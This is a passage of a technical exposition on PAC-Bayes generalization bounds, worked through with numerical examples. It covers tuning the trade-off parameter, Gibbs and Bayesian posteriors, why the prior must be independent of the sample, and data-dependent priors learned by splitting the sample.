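1 − β = 1 / ( 1 + √(1 + 2n·L_S(Q)/K) ),

a formula that Thiemann and colleagues state in terms of λ = 2(1 − β) for their own bound. In the running example, 2n·L_S(Q) is 100 and K is 23.0, which puts the best β at about 0.70. The limit there is 0.126, compared with 0.146 at β = 1/2 and 0.183 at β = 0.9.

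The best β is 1/2 when Q makes no training mistakes, and it rises towards 1 as the number of mistakes grows relative to the number of nats in the bound. At n = 100,000, with the same training error and divergence, it would be 0.95.

The figure of 0.126 would be a valid certificate if the user had chosen β = 0.70 before seeing the sample. But the formula for β contains the training error and the divergence, which the user learns only from the sample. The bounds at different β can fail on different samples, so over a continuum of values the probability that at least one fails could be well above δ.

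The remedy is to fix a short list of k values beforehand and divide δ equally among them. This adds ln k to the numerator, and the user may then report the lowest limit. With the nine values 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 the extra cost is ln 9, or 2.2 nats. The lowest limit in the running example is at β = 0.7:

0.05/0.7 + (20 + 3.0 + 2.2)/420 = 0.131.

Choosing among nine values thus raises the bound by 0.005. A finer grid would help little because the bound is flat near its minimum. At β = 0.65, for instance, it is only 0.001 above its lowest value. A shorter grid is slightly better. Values below 1/2 never give the smallest bound, so the user can drop those four, which reduces the penalty for choosing to ln 5 and the bound to 0.130. McAllester adds that there is no point in taking β very close to 1 either, because stopping at β = 0.95 raises the bound by a factor of at most 20/19.

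On the same grid of nine settings, the lowest value of Catoni's curve is 0.115, slightly below the 0.117 of the small kl bound.

Alquier describes grids for the additive bound, where λ can be anywhere between 1 and n. A grid of every whole number up to 1,000 adds a penalty of 6.9 nats. Langford and Caruana used powers of e instead. There are seven in that range, so the penalty is 1.9 nats. One of them, e^6 = 403, happens to be close to the best value in the running example, 429. The resulting bounds are 0.172 with the whole numbers and 0.162 with the powers of e, against 0.157 for a user who had guessed the best λ in advance.

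### Alternating between the two

The best posterior Q and the best trade-off parameter depend on each other. Thiemann and colleagues therefore alternate between computing the Gibbs posterior for the current value of their parameter λ and computing the best λ for that posterior. Their bound holds for all λ simultaneously, so it remains valid for the final λ and posterior without a grid of λ values.

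For the three rules above, the Gibbs posterior at λ = 1 (β = 1/2) gives a limit of 0.236. Updating λ to 0.76 lowers this to 0.223, and a further round changes it by only about 0.0001. The linear bound with a grid of nine values gives a smaller limit, 0.207, because ln 9 is smaller than the extra ln(2√n) in the bound used for these updates, which is 3.0 even at n = 100.

No step raises the bound, so the procedure settles at a local minimum. This minimum need not be global, because the bound is convex in Q and in λ separately but not jointly. Thiemann and colleagues substitute the Gibbs posterior into the bound to obtain a function of λ alone. If this function has a single minimum and no other stationary point, the procedure reaches the global minimum.

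They prove that this is the case if the training error does not vary much between rules drawn from the Gibbs posterior. One sufficient condition is

λ²n²·(variance of L_S(h) under Q) < 2·KL(Q‖P) + ln(4n/δ²)

for every λ between √(ln(2√n/δ)/n) and 1. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 14.3. At λ = 1 and a divergence of 20 nats, the number of training mistakes may then have a standard deviation of up to 7.4 across draws.

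The function of λ can satisfy this condition without being convex. Thiemann and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted rules, training errors 0 and 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.01. The left side of the condition never exceeds 0.44 and the right side is at least 15.2, so alternation still finds the global minimum.

For a finite list with a uniform prior, they translate the condition into a limit on the number of "mediocre" rules, those neither close to the best nor far behind it. In a list of 1,000 rules, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, at most eight may make between 3 and 258 more mistakes than the best one, so a list of similar classifiers would rarely meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In all of their experiments, the function had a single minimum, even when the condition failed.

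Those experiments avoided the intractable integral by using a finite list of classifiers. The learner trained many weak support vector machines on small subsamples and chose their weights by minimising a version of the bound adapted to this setup. On several standard data sets, the accuracy was comparable to that of a single support vector machine tuned by cross-validation, and training took much less computation.

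### When the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each rule by the probability that the rule gave to the observed labels, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The Gibbs posterior has the same structure, with exp(−c·n·L_S(h)) in place of the probability. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a rule gave to the correct label. With this loss, the probability that h gave to all n labels is exp(−n·L_S(h)), so Bayes' rule produces the Gibbs posterior with c = 1.

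*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) connects the bounds with Bayesian model comparison. The lowest value of n·L_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P) is −ln Z. With the log loss, Z is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gave to the observed labels. A model with a higher marginal likelihood therefore has a lower PAC-Bayes bound, provided the losses have the same range.

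Suppose one model consists of a single rule with a total log loss of 60 nats on the sample. A second model has 1,000 equally weighted rules, one with a total loss of 50 nats and the rest far worse. Then −ln Z is 60 for the first model and about 50 + ln 1,000 = 56.9 for the second, so both criteria favour the second. If the second model had a million rules, its −ln Z would be about 63.8 and both would favour the first. This preference for models that do not spread their prior too thinly is known as the Bayesian Occam's razor. The PAC-Bayes argument justifies it by assuming only that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, so no rule in the model has to describe the data correctly.

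The argument has a gap because the log loss has no upper limit, so Germain and colleagues first exclude every rule whose log loss could fall outside an interval from a to b. Once the loss is divided by b − a, the Bayesian posterior minimises Catoni's bound with C = b − a. The linear bound has a matching β, equal to 1 − (b − a)/2, only when the interval is shorter than 2. If the interval starts at 0, every rule must therefore always give the correct label a probability above 0.135.

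The result extends to unbounded losses with well-behaved tails, but the extended bound contains a constant that does not shrink as n grows. For linear regression, this constant depends on the noise level and the true coefficients, neither of which the user knows.

### The weight that Bayes' rule gives to a mistake

With the zero-one loss, Bayes' rule needs a model of how labels go wrong. The simplest assumes that each label is the rule's prediction, flipped with probability η. A rule with k training mistakes then gives the labels a probability of η^k·(1 − η)^(n−k). Each extra mistake multiplies its posterior weight by η/(1 − η), so Bayes' rule gives the Gibbs posterior with

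c = ln( (1 − η)/η ).

Setting β = 1/2 (c = 1) corresponds to a noise level of 0.27, and β = 0.9 to 0.45. A Bayesian who believes that 5% of labels are noise would use c = 2.94, which is outside the range of the linear bound. In the running example, where the training error is 0.05, the bound is lowest at c = 0.60, which corresponds to 35% label noise. The posterior that minimises the bound is therefore much warmer than the Bayesian one.

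Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, show that the Bayesian weight can be too large however much data there is. They study the learner that minimises

n·H(L_S(Q)) + λ·KL(Q‖P),

where H(q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q and both terms are in bits. The solution is a Gibbs posterior with c = ln((1 − q)/q)/λ, where q is the training error of Q itself. At λ = 1 this is an empirical Bayes procedure, which estimates η from the data by maximising the marginal likelihood and then applies Bayes' rule with that estimate.

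Suppose some posterior with a small divergence from the prior has true error L*. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the true error of the learner with λ = 1 approaches 1 − 2^(−H(L*)) as n grows, which is 0.18 for L* = 0.05.

Their construction shows why. It has one good rule, with true error 0.05 and a fixed share of the prior, and an infinite list of bad rules whose prior weights decrease slowly. Each bad rule has true error L′ and makes mistakes independently of the others. Encoding the good rule's training mistakes takes about n·H(0.05), or 0.286n, bits. A bad rule makes no training mistakes with probability (1 − L′)^n, so one that makes none appears among roughly the first (1 − L′)^(−n) on the list. Encoding that rule using the prior takes about n·log₂(1/(1 − L′)) bits. For any L′ below 0.18 this is less than 0.286n, so the learner chooses the bad rule on nearly every large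 sample.

Larger fixed values of λ reduce the excess error but don't eliminate it. The excess error vanishes if λ grows with n but more slowly than n/log n, and λ of order √n gives the best rate. If λ grows faster than n, the posterior stays too close to the prior to learn. In Bayesian terms, a growing λ amounts to a prior on the noise level that concentrates increasingly on η = 1/2 as the sample grows. No fixed prior on η helps, which is awkward for a Bayesian, whose prior beliefs about noise should not depend on the number of examples.

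Minimising the linear bound over β gives a similar scaling. For a fixed training error and divergence, 1 − β shrinks like 1/√n at the best β, and c shrinks with it. The two objectives differ, though, and Zhu and colleagues leave the exact relation between their learner and the linear one open. They also prove that their lower limits apply to the full Bayesian posterior, which averages over η, but they do not establish whether a growing λ fixes the problem there.

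### Bounds for cold Gibbs posteriors

Gibbs posteriors also arise outside PAC-Bayes theory. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds random noise to gradient descent, approaches one if it runs long enough. The inverse temperature in these applications is often above n, so c > 1 and β < 1/2. The linear bound is never at its lowest for such values of β.

For one rule h drawn from a Gibbs posterior, with losses between 0 and 1, the complexity term is at most c·n nats for any data. At c = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the small kl bound with this maximum limits the true error of a rule without training mistakes to 0.635, which is worse than guessing between two labels. A bound that doesn't depend on the data couldn't do much better in this regime, because it would also have to hold for random labels, which a large network can fit perfectly while its true error stays at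 1/2.

Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, replaces c·n with a quantity that depends on the data. Let V(u) be the prior mass of all rules with training error at most u. Counting only the rules in this set gives a lower limit on Z, and hence, for every number r,

ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) ≤ c·n·r + ln( 1/V(L_S(h) + r) ).

The minimum of the right-hand side over r replaces the complexity term in the small kl bound for a drawn rule. The small kl does not contain the temperature, so the user may choose the temperature after seeing the data.

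The bound for one drawn rule thus tightens with the prior mass of all rules that fit about as well. If a positive fraction f of the prior mass attains the lowest training error, the complexity term is at most ln(1/f) at every temperature. Maurer shows that such a fraction exists in two-label classification when some rule separates the training examples with a positive margin, the prior has a positive density everywhere, and the rules' outputs can shift by a constant. The result supports the common belief that networks generalise better when training ends in a wide minimum of the loss.

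Maurer concedes that the bound seems impossible to compute. For 10,000 handwritten digits and a true error near 1%, the calculation requires a prior mass of only about 4 × 10^(−44) on rules with a training error below 0.1%. This requirement is small enough to make the bound plausible, but the mass is too small to estimate by drawing rules from the prior.

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, found a more practical method. It uses the identity from statistical mechanics that −ln Z equals the area under the curve of the Gibbs posterior's training error against inverse temperature. In the example with three rules, the training error falls from 0.103 at an inverse temperature of zero to 0.053 at 100, and the area under the curve is 5.79. Subtracting the inverse temperature times the final training error,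 100 × 0.0527 = 5.27, leaves the KL divergence of 0.52.

For a drawn rule h without training mistakes, the whole area A counts, and with probability at least 1 − δ

L(h) ≤ 2( A + ln(2√n/δ) )/n.

An area of 20 nats with n = 1,000 gives a limit of 0.054. With random labels, the training error stays high until the temperature is very low, which makes the area large. The training-error curve at high temperatures therefore already shows whether the cold posterior will generalise.

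The user can estimate the curve by training at a series of temperatures. However, Langevin methods reach the Gibbs posterior only approximately, and the known convergence guarantees are too weak to correct for this in practice. Maurer and colleagues therefore calibrate the area under the curve against a run on random labels, where the true error is known to be 1/2. The calibrated bounds were close to the test errors of networks trained on three standard image datasets. Because the calibration is a heuristic, these values are predictions that the theorem does not guarantee.

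### Counting the directions that matter

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, bound the excess risk, which is the true risk of the Gibbs posterior minus that of the best rule in the set. Their main result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most a constant times

( Λ·ln n + ln(2/δ) + a term that does not depend on n ) / n.

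As ε shrinks, the prior mass of rules with excess risk below ε falls in proportion to ε^Λ, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent Λ is called the real log canonical threshold. In a regular model with d parameters, the excess risk grows quadratically in every direction around a single best rule, so Λ is d/2. In an overparameterised model, many directions leave the predictions unchanged, so Λ can be much smaller. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides methods from algebraic geometry for computing Λ.

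One example is matrix completion, where the learner fills in a large table from a few noisy entries by writing it as a product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 20 table of true rank 2, fitted with an inner dimension of 10, the formula gives Λ = 1,090, compared with 5,100 for half the number of parameters. For ReLU networks, Λ is at most half the number of parameters of the smallest network that represents the true function, however large the trained network is, as long as the trained network contains such a network.

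The theorem requires more assumptions than the linear bound. The parameters must lie in a bounded region, and the variance of the excess loss must be at most proportional to its mean. This variance condition holds for squared loss with bounded predictions and light-tailed noise, and for logistic loss when no label is nearly certain. The weight c must also stay below a limit that depends on the constants in this condition.

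The result explains a rate but does not certify a particular classifier. To do so, the user would have to know Λ, which depends on the unknown true function. The term that does not depend on n can also be large. In matrix completion, Wang and Yang bound it by a multiple of H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, where H is the inner dimension and d₁ and d₂ are the side lengths of the table. In the example above, H²(d₁ + d₂) is 102,000, while Λ·ln n is about 15,000 at a million observations.

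## Why the prior must be independent of the data

The linear bound grows with the KL divergence of Q from P. A learner who chose P after seeing the sample could set P equal to Q, which makes the divergence zero. The theorem therefore requires P to be independent of the examples used to compute the training error. Without that condition, the formula can give an error bound close to zero for a useless classifier.

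### A memoriser with a near-perfect score

Suppose every label is the toss of a fair coin, whatever the input, and no input ever occurs twice, as with a measurement taken to unlimited precision. Every rule then has a true error of 1/2. The learner stores the n training examples in a table and returns the memoriser, a rule that predicts the stored label for any input in the table and 0 for any other input. The memoriser has a training error of 0, but its true error is still 1/2.

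Now let P and Q both put all their weight on this rule, so that KL(Q‖P) = 0. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 1/2, the formula gives

0/0.5 + (0 + ln 20)/500 = 0.006.

Under the theorem, the bound can fail on at most 5% of samples, but this one fails on every sample. The gap between the bound and the true error grows with more data. With 100,000 examples, the formula gives 0.00006, while the true error is still 1/2.

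Large neural networks can behave like the memoriser. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, recount experiments in which Zhang and co-authors trained such networks on two standard image collections with randomised labels. The training error still fell to about zero, and training took only a little longer. CIFAR-10, one of the collections, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a network trained on random labels has a true error of about 0.9. If a user centred both P and Q on the trained weights, with a spread too narrow to cause training mistakes, the formula would give 0.0001.

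When the labels are fair coin tosses, no prior fixed in advance can give a useful bound on average for a posterior that makes no training mistakes. Any given rule matches n tosses with probability 2^(−n), so the rules that fit the whole sample have an average prior mass of 2^(−n). A posterior without training mistakes puts all its weight on these rules, so its KL divergence from the prior is at least the logarithm of one over their prior mass. By Jensen's inequality, this is on average at least n·ln 2, or 693 nats for 1,000 examples. The linear bound at β = 1/2 then averages at least 1.39, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. This is the correct outcome, since random labels leave nothing to learn.

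### The step of the proof that fails

The proof of the linear bound starts from a single rule, fixed before the sample, and shows that the sample-average of exp(n·D_γ) is at most 1. At β = 1/2, where γ = −1, a rule with true error 1/2 and no training mistakes has

D_γ(0, 1/2) = −ln(1/2 + e^(−1)/2) = 0.380,

so exp(n·D_γ) is exp(380), or about 10^165. A fixed rule reaches this value only if it happens to match all 1,000 tosses. The probability of that is about exp(−693), so the event adds next to nothing to the average. The memoriser reaches exp(380) on every sample, and its average is therefore exp(380) instead of at most 1.

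An example with a sample of one toss and two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", shows why the proof does not cover this case. The table gives exp(D_γ) for each rule and each possible sample.

| Rule | Label is 0 | Label is 1 | Average over samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 0.54 | 1.46 | 1 |

A fixed prior gives each row a weight that is the same in both columns. The average over the whole table is then 1 for any choice of weights, whether the average is taken over rules or over samples first. The proof relies on this when it swaps the two averages. A prior that depends on the sample can change its weights from column to column. If it always puts all its weight on the rule that fits, the average is 1.46, although each rule on its own averages 1. With 1,000 tosses, the factor 1.46 appears once per toss, and the product is about exp(380).

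Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, show that the rest of the proof does not need a fixed prior. Let P_S be a prior that may depend on the sample, and let ξ be the average of exp(n·D_γ) over samples and over rules drawn from P_S. Their general theorem then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's posterior satisfies

D_γ(L_S(Q), L(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P_S) + ln(ξ/δ) ) / n.

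If the prior is independent of the sample, the swap gives ξ ≤ 1, and the usual bound follows. For the memoriser, ln ξ is 380. Including this term and solving for L(Q) gives a limit of 0.503, just above the true error of 0.5. The false limit of 0.006 comes entirely from omitting those 380 nats.

A prior that depends on the whole sample can therefore still be used if we can bound ξ by some other argument. Rivasplata and colleagues do this for certain priors that change little when one example changes.

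### What independence allows

*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states that P need only be independent of the sample used to compute the empirical error. Authors often call such a prior "data-free", which suggests a stricter rule than the theorem needs.

P may depend on the distribution D, as Dziugaite and Roy (2018) note in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*. This follows directly from the proof, because a prior computed from D is the same for every sample, even though D is unknown. For example, a user who knew the best rule for D could put all of P on that rule. Nobody can build such a prior exactly, but theorists use priors like this to study how tight a bound could become.

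The prior P may be derived from a separate data set W. For each possible W, P is a fixed distribution and S still consists of n independent draws from D, so the bound fails with probability at most δ. The same then holds on average over W. W need not come from D, so a prior centred on a network trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles is legitimate in a bound for tweets, as long as the examples in L_S are tweets. The user may also split one data set, using one part for the prior and the other for the training error.

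The prior P can also depend on random numbers. Training usually starts from random weights, and many users centre P on these because the final weights are often closer to them than to zero. The starting weights are drawn independently of the sample S, so the bound holds. It no longer holds as stated if the user trains from 20 different starting points and reports only the lowest bound, because the choice of prior then depends on S.

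P cannot depend on the examples in L_S, including their inputs. Suppose the correct label is always 0 and inputs never repeat. A rule that predicts 0 on the 1,000 sample inputs and 1 everywhere else has training error 0 and true error 1. A user can write this rule down from the inputs alone. If P and Q both put all their weight on this rule, the bound is 0.006 as before, even though the true error is 1.

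The prior must be statistically independent of the sample S, although the condition is usually worded as choosing the prior "before seeing the data". The user can compute a valid prior after collecting S if the computation doesn't use S, but a prior built years earlier is invalid if it came from examples that also appear in S.

### Picking one of several priors after seeing the data

Suppose the user lists K priors in advance, looks at S, and picks the one that gives the lowest bound. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Mukherjee, 2020) proves that if the bound for each prior fails with probability at most δ, all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − Kδ. Keeping the total failure probability at δ therefore adds ln K to the numerator, just as a grid of K values of β does.

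In the running example, the limit at β = 1/2 rises from 0.146 to 0.151 for ten candidates and to 0.160 for a thousand. Using K candidates lowers the limit if the best of them reduces the KL divergence by more than ln K nats compared with the prior that the user would otherwise have fixed. Mukherjee uses the result for neural networks, with a grid of 314 angles crossed with a second grid of weight sizes. The angles alone add ln 314, or 5.7 nats.

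Alquier obtains the same price from a single prior. Give candidate number j a weight p(j), with weights that sum to 1, and let P be the mixture of all the candidates P_j in these proportions. The mixture is fixed in advance, so the ordinary theorem applies to it. At every rule, P is at least p(j)·P_j, and hence

KL(Q‖P) ≤ KL(Q‖P_j) + ln(1/p(j)).

Equal weights give a penalty of ln K. The penalty can be smaller when the candidates are similar, as with copies of a single rule.

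The memoriser is an extreme case of choosing the prior from the data without accounting for that choice in the bound. Even if the user knew the 1,000 inputs beforehand, there would be 2^1,000 ways to label them, each with its own memoriser. A union bound over one prior for each memoriser would add 693 nats to the KL term, the same as the KL divergence that a valid prior must incur on average.

### Tuning the prior's width

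A Gaussian prior needs a standard deviation σ, and users seldom know a good value in advance. Suppose the posterior has ten parameters, each with standard deviation 0.1 and a mean 0.1 away from the prior's mean. With σ = 1, the divergence is 18.1 nats. It falls to its minimum of 3.5 nats when σ² equals the posterior variance plus the average squared distance between the means, which is 0.02 here. But the posterior is computed from S, so a prior with this σ depends on S too.

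Dziugaite and Roy (2017) choose the prior variance from a grid, an idea they take from Langford and Caruana. The allowed values are c·exp(−j/b) for j = 1, 2, 3, ..., with b and c fixed in advance. The jth value gets a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²), and these probabilities sum to δ over the infinite grid. They treat the variance as continuous during training and move it to a grid value only when they compute the final bound.

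The next table applies this to the ten parameters, with b = c = 1 and the other numbers from the running example. The best grid value is j = 4, which gives a variance of 0.018.

| Prior variance | KL divergence | Price of selection | Linear bound, β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 18.1 | 0 | 0.142 |
| 0.02, tuned on S | 3.5 | not paid | 0.113, invalid |
| 0.018, from the grid | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.120 |

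The grid keeps most of the gain. Tuning one shared variance on S violates the independence requirement only slightly, with a penalty of about three nats here. Tuning a separate variance for each parameter is much more serious. A grid for each of the ten would bring a total penalty of 32.7 nats, more than the 14.7 that tuning saves, and the penalty grows with every further parameter.

In experiments on image classifiers, Dziugaite and colleagues gave every weight the prior variance that minimised the KL divergence, to see how much of the bound came from a badly shaped prior. They state that the resulting bound is invalid. It was substantially lower than the valid bound when the prior's centre did not depend on the data, but only slightly lower when they had learned the centre from a large separate part of the data. The shape of the prior therefore seems to matter less once its centre is good.

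The same researchers tried about a dozen shared variances for their valid bounds, from 3 × 10^(−8) to 10^(−2). A union bound over twelve values adds 2.5 nats to the complexity term. When the training error is computed on 60,000 images, this raises the linear bound at β = 1/2 by less than 0.0001.

### Pretraining on overlapping data

Centring P on a pretrained network is valid if the network's training data are independent of S. If those data include examples from S, the network may have memorised them, and P then depends on S.

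In the coin-toss example, suppose 200 of the 1,000 examples were in the pretraining data, the network has memorised them, and P and Q are both concentrated on its weights. The network makes no mistakes on those 200 and is wrong on about half of the other 800, so its training error is about 0.40. At β = 0.9 the formula gives 0.461, which is below the true error of 0.5. At β = 1/2 it gives 0.806, which is above the true error only because the bound is so loose there.

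The user can remove any examples known to overlap from L_S and reduce n accordingly. With the remaining 800, the training error is about 0.50 and the limit at β = 0.9 is 0.576. The learner may still use all 1,000 examples to choose Q, since the theorem holds for every Q. If both collections come from the same finite pool, the remaining examples represent only the part of the pool that was not in the pretraining data, so the bound covers only new examples from that part.

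When the prior P comes from a network trained on text or images from the open internet, a user often can't tell which training examples are also in S, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. P can also depend on S without any network, for example when a researcher chooses P because it gave low bounds on a public data set and then computes a new bound on the same data.

### The prior as a reference distribution

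A Bayesian prior expresses what someone believes, or is willing to assume, about how the data arise. In McAllester's account, Bayesian inference starts with a joint distribution over rules and situations, which determines the probability of a rule given the data. PAC-Bayes theory starts with a distribution over situations, set by nature, and a distribution over rules, which expresses the learner's bias, and it assumes no relation between the two.

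A Bayesian conclusion can be false when the prior is poor. Suppose a Bayesian is as confident that a fixed rule's error rate is near 1% as if the rule had already made 100 mistakes on 10,000 examples. The rule then makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 new examples. Bayes' rule pools the two records and gives a 95% probability that the error rate is below 1.6%. If the true rate is 5%, this conclusion is false, and almost any other sample of 1,000 would have led to a similar false conclusion. The Bayesian calculation is correct on average over error rates drawn from the prior, but this prior gives almost no probability to rates near 5%.

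A poor prior raises a PAC-Bayes bound but does not invalidate it. As Dziugaite and colleagues write, "every valid prior yields a valid bound." For example, if Q is a Gaussian with training error 0.05, and P is a Gaussian of the same width σ centred 6.3σ away, the KL divergence is 20 nats and the bound at β = 1/2 is 0.146. At a distance of 20σ the bound is 0.506, and at 30σ it is 1.006, which is vacuous. Each of these bounds holds with the stated confidence, whatever the data distribution.

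The word "prior" is arguably misleading here, because it suggests that a mistaken prior makes the bound false or that the learner must update it by Bayes' rule. Rivasplata and colleagues describe P as an "analytical device" that the learning algorithm may or may not use. The term "data-dependent prior" is also confusing because it has several meanings. Mukherjee uses it for a prior chosen from a list of K priors fixed in advance, which adds a ln K term to the bound. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* uses it for a prior trained on a separate part of the data, which adds no term but leaves fewer examples for computing the bound. Rivasplata and colleagues also use it for priors that depend on the same examples as L_S, for which the usual bound fails unless the user can limit ξ.

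Dziugaite and colleagues explain that P is called a prior because it must be independent of the data in the empirical risk. The name can still be misread in its Bayesian sense. That sense is exactly right in one case, since with the log loss and a suitable weight the Gibbs posterior is what Bayes' rule produces from P. "Reference distribution" would describe the role of P more accurately, but "prior" is too well established to change.

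The bound allows any P chosen without the data, but such a P is usually far from the posterior Q. A learner can avoid the divergence term by keeping Q equal to P, but Dziugaite and Roy observed in 2018 that a P chosen this way usually predicts poorly. If the learner moves Q to fit the sample, the divergence is often the largest term in the bound. Keeping it small would require placing P near where training will end up, which is mostly guesswork with an ordinary data-free prior.

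## Priors learned from data without breaking the bound

A good prior puts its weight on the rules that the learning algorithm is likely to return. For a given algorithm, one prior is provably the best for the linear bound, but it depends on the unknown distribution D. Users therefore have to approximate it from data, and each method has a drawback.

### The best prior for a given algorithm

Suppose an algorithm turns each sample S into a posterior Q(S). The oracle prior P* is the average of Q(S) over samples of size n drawn from D. To draw a rule from P*, one would draw a fresh sample from D, run the algorithm on it, and draw a rule from the resulting posterior. P* depends on D and the algorithm but not on the observed sample, so it is a valid prior for the theorem.

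Write E for the average over samples. The average of the linear bound is

E[L_S(Q(S))]/β + ( E[KL(Q(S)‖P)] + ln(1/δ) ) / (2β(1 − β)n),

and the prior P affects only the average divergence. For any P, the log ratio of Q(S) to P is the log ratio of Q(S) to P* plus the log ratio of P* to P. Averaging the latter over rules from Q(S), and then over samples, is the same as averaging it over rules from P*. Therefore

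E[KL(Q(S)‖P)] = E[KL(Q(S)‖P*)] + KL(P*‖P).

The last term is zero when P = P* and positive otherwise. So the oracle prior minimises the average linear bound for every β and δ, and any other prior increases the average KL divergence by KL(P*‖P) nats.

Langford and Blum, in *Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, made this observation for rules without training mistakes, where the Occam bound is linear in ln(1/P(h)). They also noticed that it fails for the square-root version of that bound, where P* minimises the average squared gap instead of the average gap. Suppose an algorithm returns rule A on 90% of samples and rule B on the rest. The oracle prior gives A a weight of 0.9, which is best for the linear bound. With δ = 0.05, the weight that minimises the average square-root gap is about 0.92. The difference is small here, but the identity above no longer determines which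 prior is best. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that, for bounds that apply a concave function to the divergence, the oracle prior minimises only an upper limit on the average bound.

The remaining term, E[KL(Q(S)‖P*)], is the mutual information I(h; S) between the sample and the learned rule. It measures how much the sample reveals about the returned rule. An algorithm that ignores its data has zero mutual information. An algorithm that memorises 1,000 labels set by fair coin tosses at known inputs has 693 nats, so its average divergence from any valid prior is at least that large.

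Mutual information can be large even for an algorithm that generalises well. Suppose Q(S) is a Gaussian with standard deviation s in each of d parameters, and its centre varies between samples as a Gaussian with standard deviation v in each parameter. The oracle prior is then a Gaussian with variance s² + v² in each parameter, and the mutual information is (d/2)·ln(1 + v²/s²). If v equals s, the mutual information is 3.5 nats for ten parameters but about 347,000 nats for a million. With a million parameters and 1,000 examples, the bound is vacuous even with the best possible fixed prior.

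Computing P* requires knowing D. Langford and Blum approximate it for algorithms that build a rule through a series of choices, by assuming that all available options are equally likely at each step. For example, an algorithm might search 100 yes/no features for a few such that the label is positive whenever at least one of them is present. If it picks three features one at a time and then stops, the negative log prior probability of that sequence is ln 101 + ln 100 + ln 99 + ln 98, or 18.4 nats. Equal weights on all 2^100 sets of features would give 69.3 nats. This prior uses the structure of the algorithm but no data.

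### Splitting the sample

The usual way to learn a prior is to divide S into S₁, with m examples, and S₂, with the other n − m. The user computes P from S₁ and measures the training error on S₂ alone, which keeps P independent of the examples in the error estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q then satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L_S₂(Q)/β + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2β(1 − β)(n − m)).

The learner may still train Q on all n examples, including those in S₂, so S₂ is not an ordinary test set. If the learner trains on S₁ only and sets Q equal to P, the divergence is zero and S₂ serves as a test set.

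Learning the prior from S₁ leaves fewer examples in the denominator of the bound. In the running example at β = 1/2, using 500 of the 1,000 examples for the prior doubles the weight of each nat of divergence. If the training error on S₂ is still 0.05, the split lowers the bound from 0.146 only if it cuts the divergence from 20 nats to below 8.5. A divergence of 5 nats would give a bound of 0.132. With 900 examples in S₁, even a divergence of zero would give 0.160, because the ln(1/δ) term alone adds 0.060.

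Ambroladze and co-authors proposed such priors in 2007 and found that giving up part of the data does not always pay, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recount in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*. Dziugaite and colleagues worked out when it does. For a given S₁, the best prior is the average of Q(S) over all ways of completing S₁ with fresh examples. They call it the data-dependent oracle prior. By the same proof as before, its average divergence is the conditional mutual information I(h; S | S₁), which measures what the sample reveals about the rule to someone who already knows S₁. The average linear bound with this prior is at most the average bound with P* if and only if

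I(h; S)/n − I(h; S | S₁)/(n − m) ≥ 2(1 − β)·B + ln(1/δ)·m/(n(n − m)).

The left side, the information rate gain, is the reduction in nats per example used for the error estimate. B is the excess bias, the average amount by which the training error on S₂ exceeds that on all of S. It is zero if the user picks S₁ at random. The last term is the increase from dividing ln(1/δ) by fewer examples. With n = 1,000, m = 500 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.003 nats per example.

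The gain is positive exactly when the m examples in S₁ carry more than a fraction m/n of the sample's information about the rule. This follows because I(h; S) is the sum of I(h; S₁), the information in S₁ alone, and I(h; S | S₁), the information added by the remaining examples. An algorithm that ignores the order of its examples never meets this condition. Since the examples are independent, each one adds at least as much information about the rule as the one before it, so the first m carry at most a fraction m/n of the total. For such an algorithm, no split gives a lower average bound than P*. A split can still help in practice, because the user does not have P* and the realistic alternative is a prior that ignores D.

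### An example where the split is essential

Algorithms that process examples in sequence can depend much more on early examples than on later ones. Dziugaite and colleagues adapted an example by Nagarajan and Kolter to show how much this matters. Each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has a few coordinates that contain the label times a fixed vector, and 1,000 others that contain only Gaussian noise. The algorithm starts with zero weights and passes once through n = 100 examples, adding the t-th input, multiplied by its label and by 1/t, to the weights. It then adds Gaussian noise of variance κ to each weight on a noise coordinate, and the distribution of the resulting weights is Q(S).

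The resulting classifier is almost always right, because the signal adds up over the examples and outweighs the noise. But the first example's noise enters the weights at full strength and the hundredth's at one hundredth of it, so the first example contributes 61% of the variance that the data cause in the noise weights. A prior chosen without the first example must allow for that variance in 1,000 directions.

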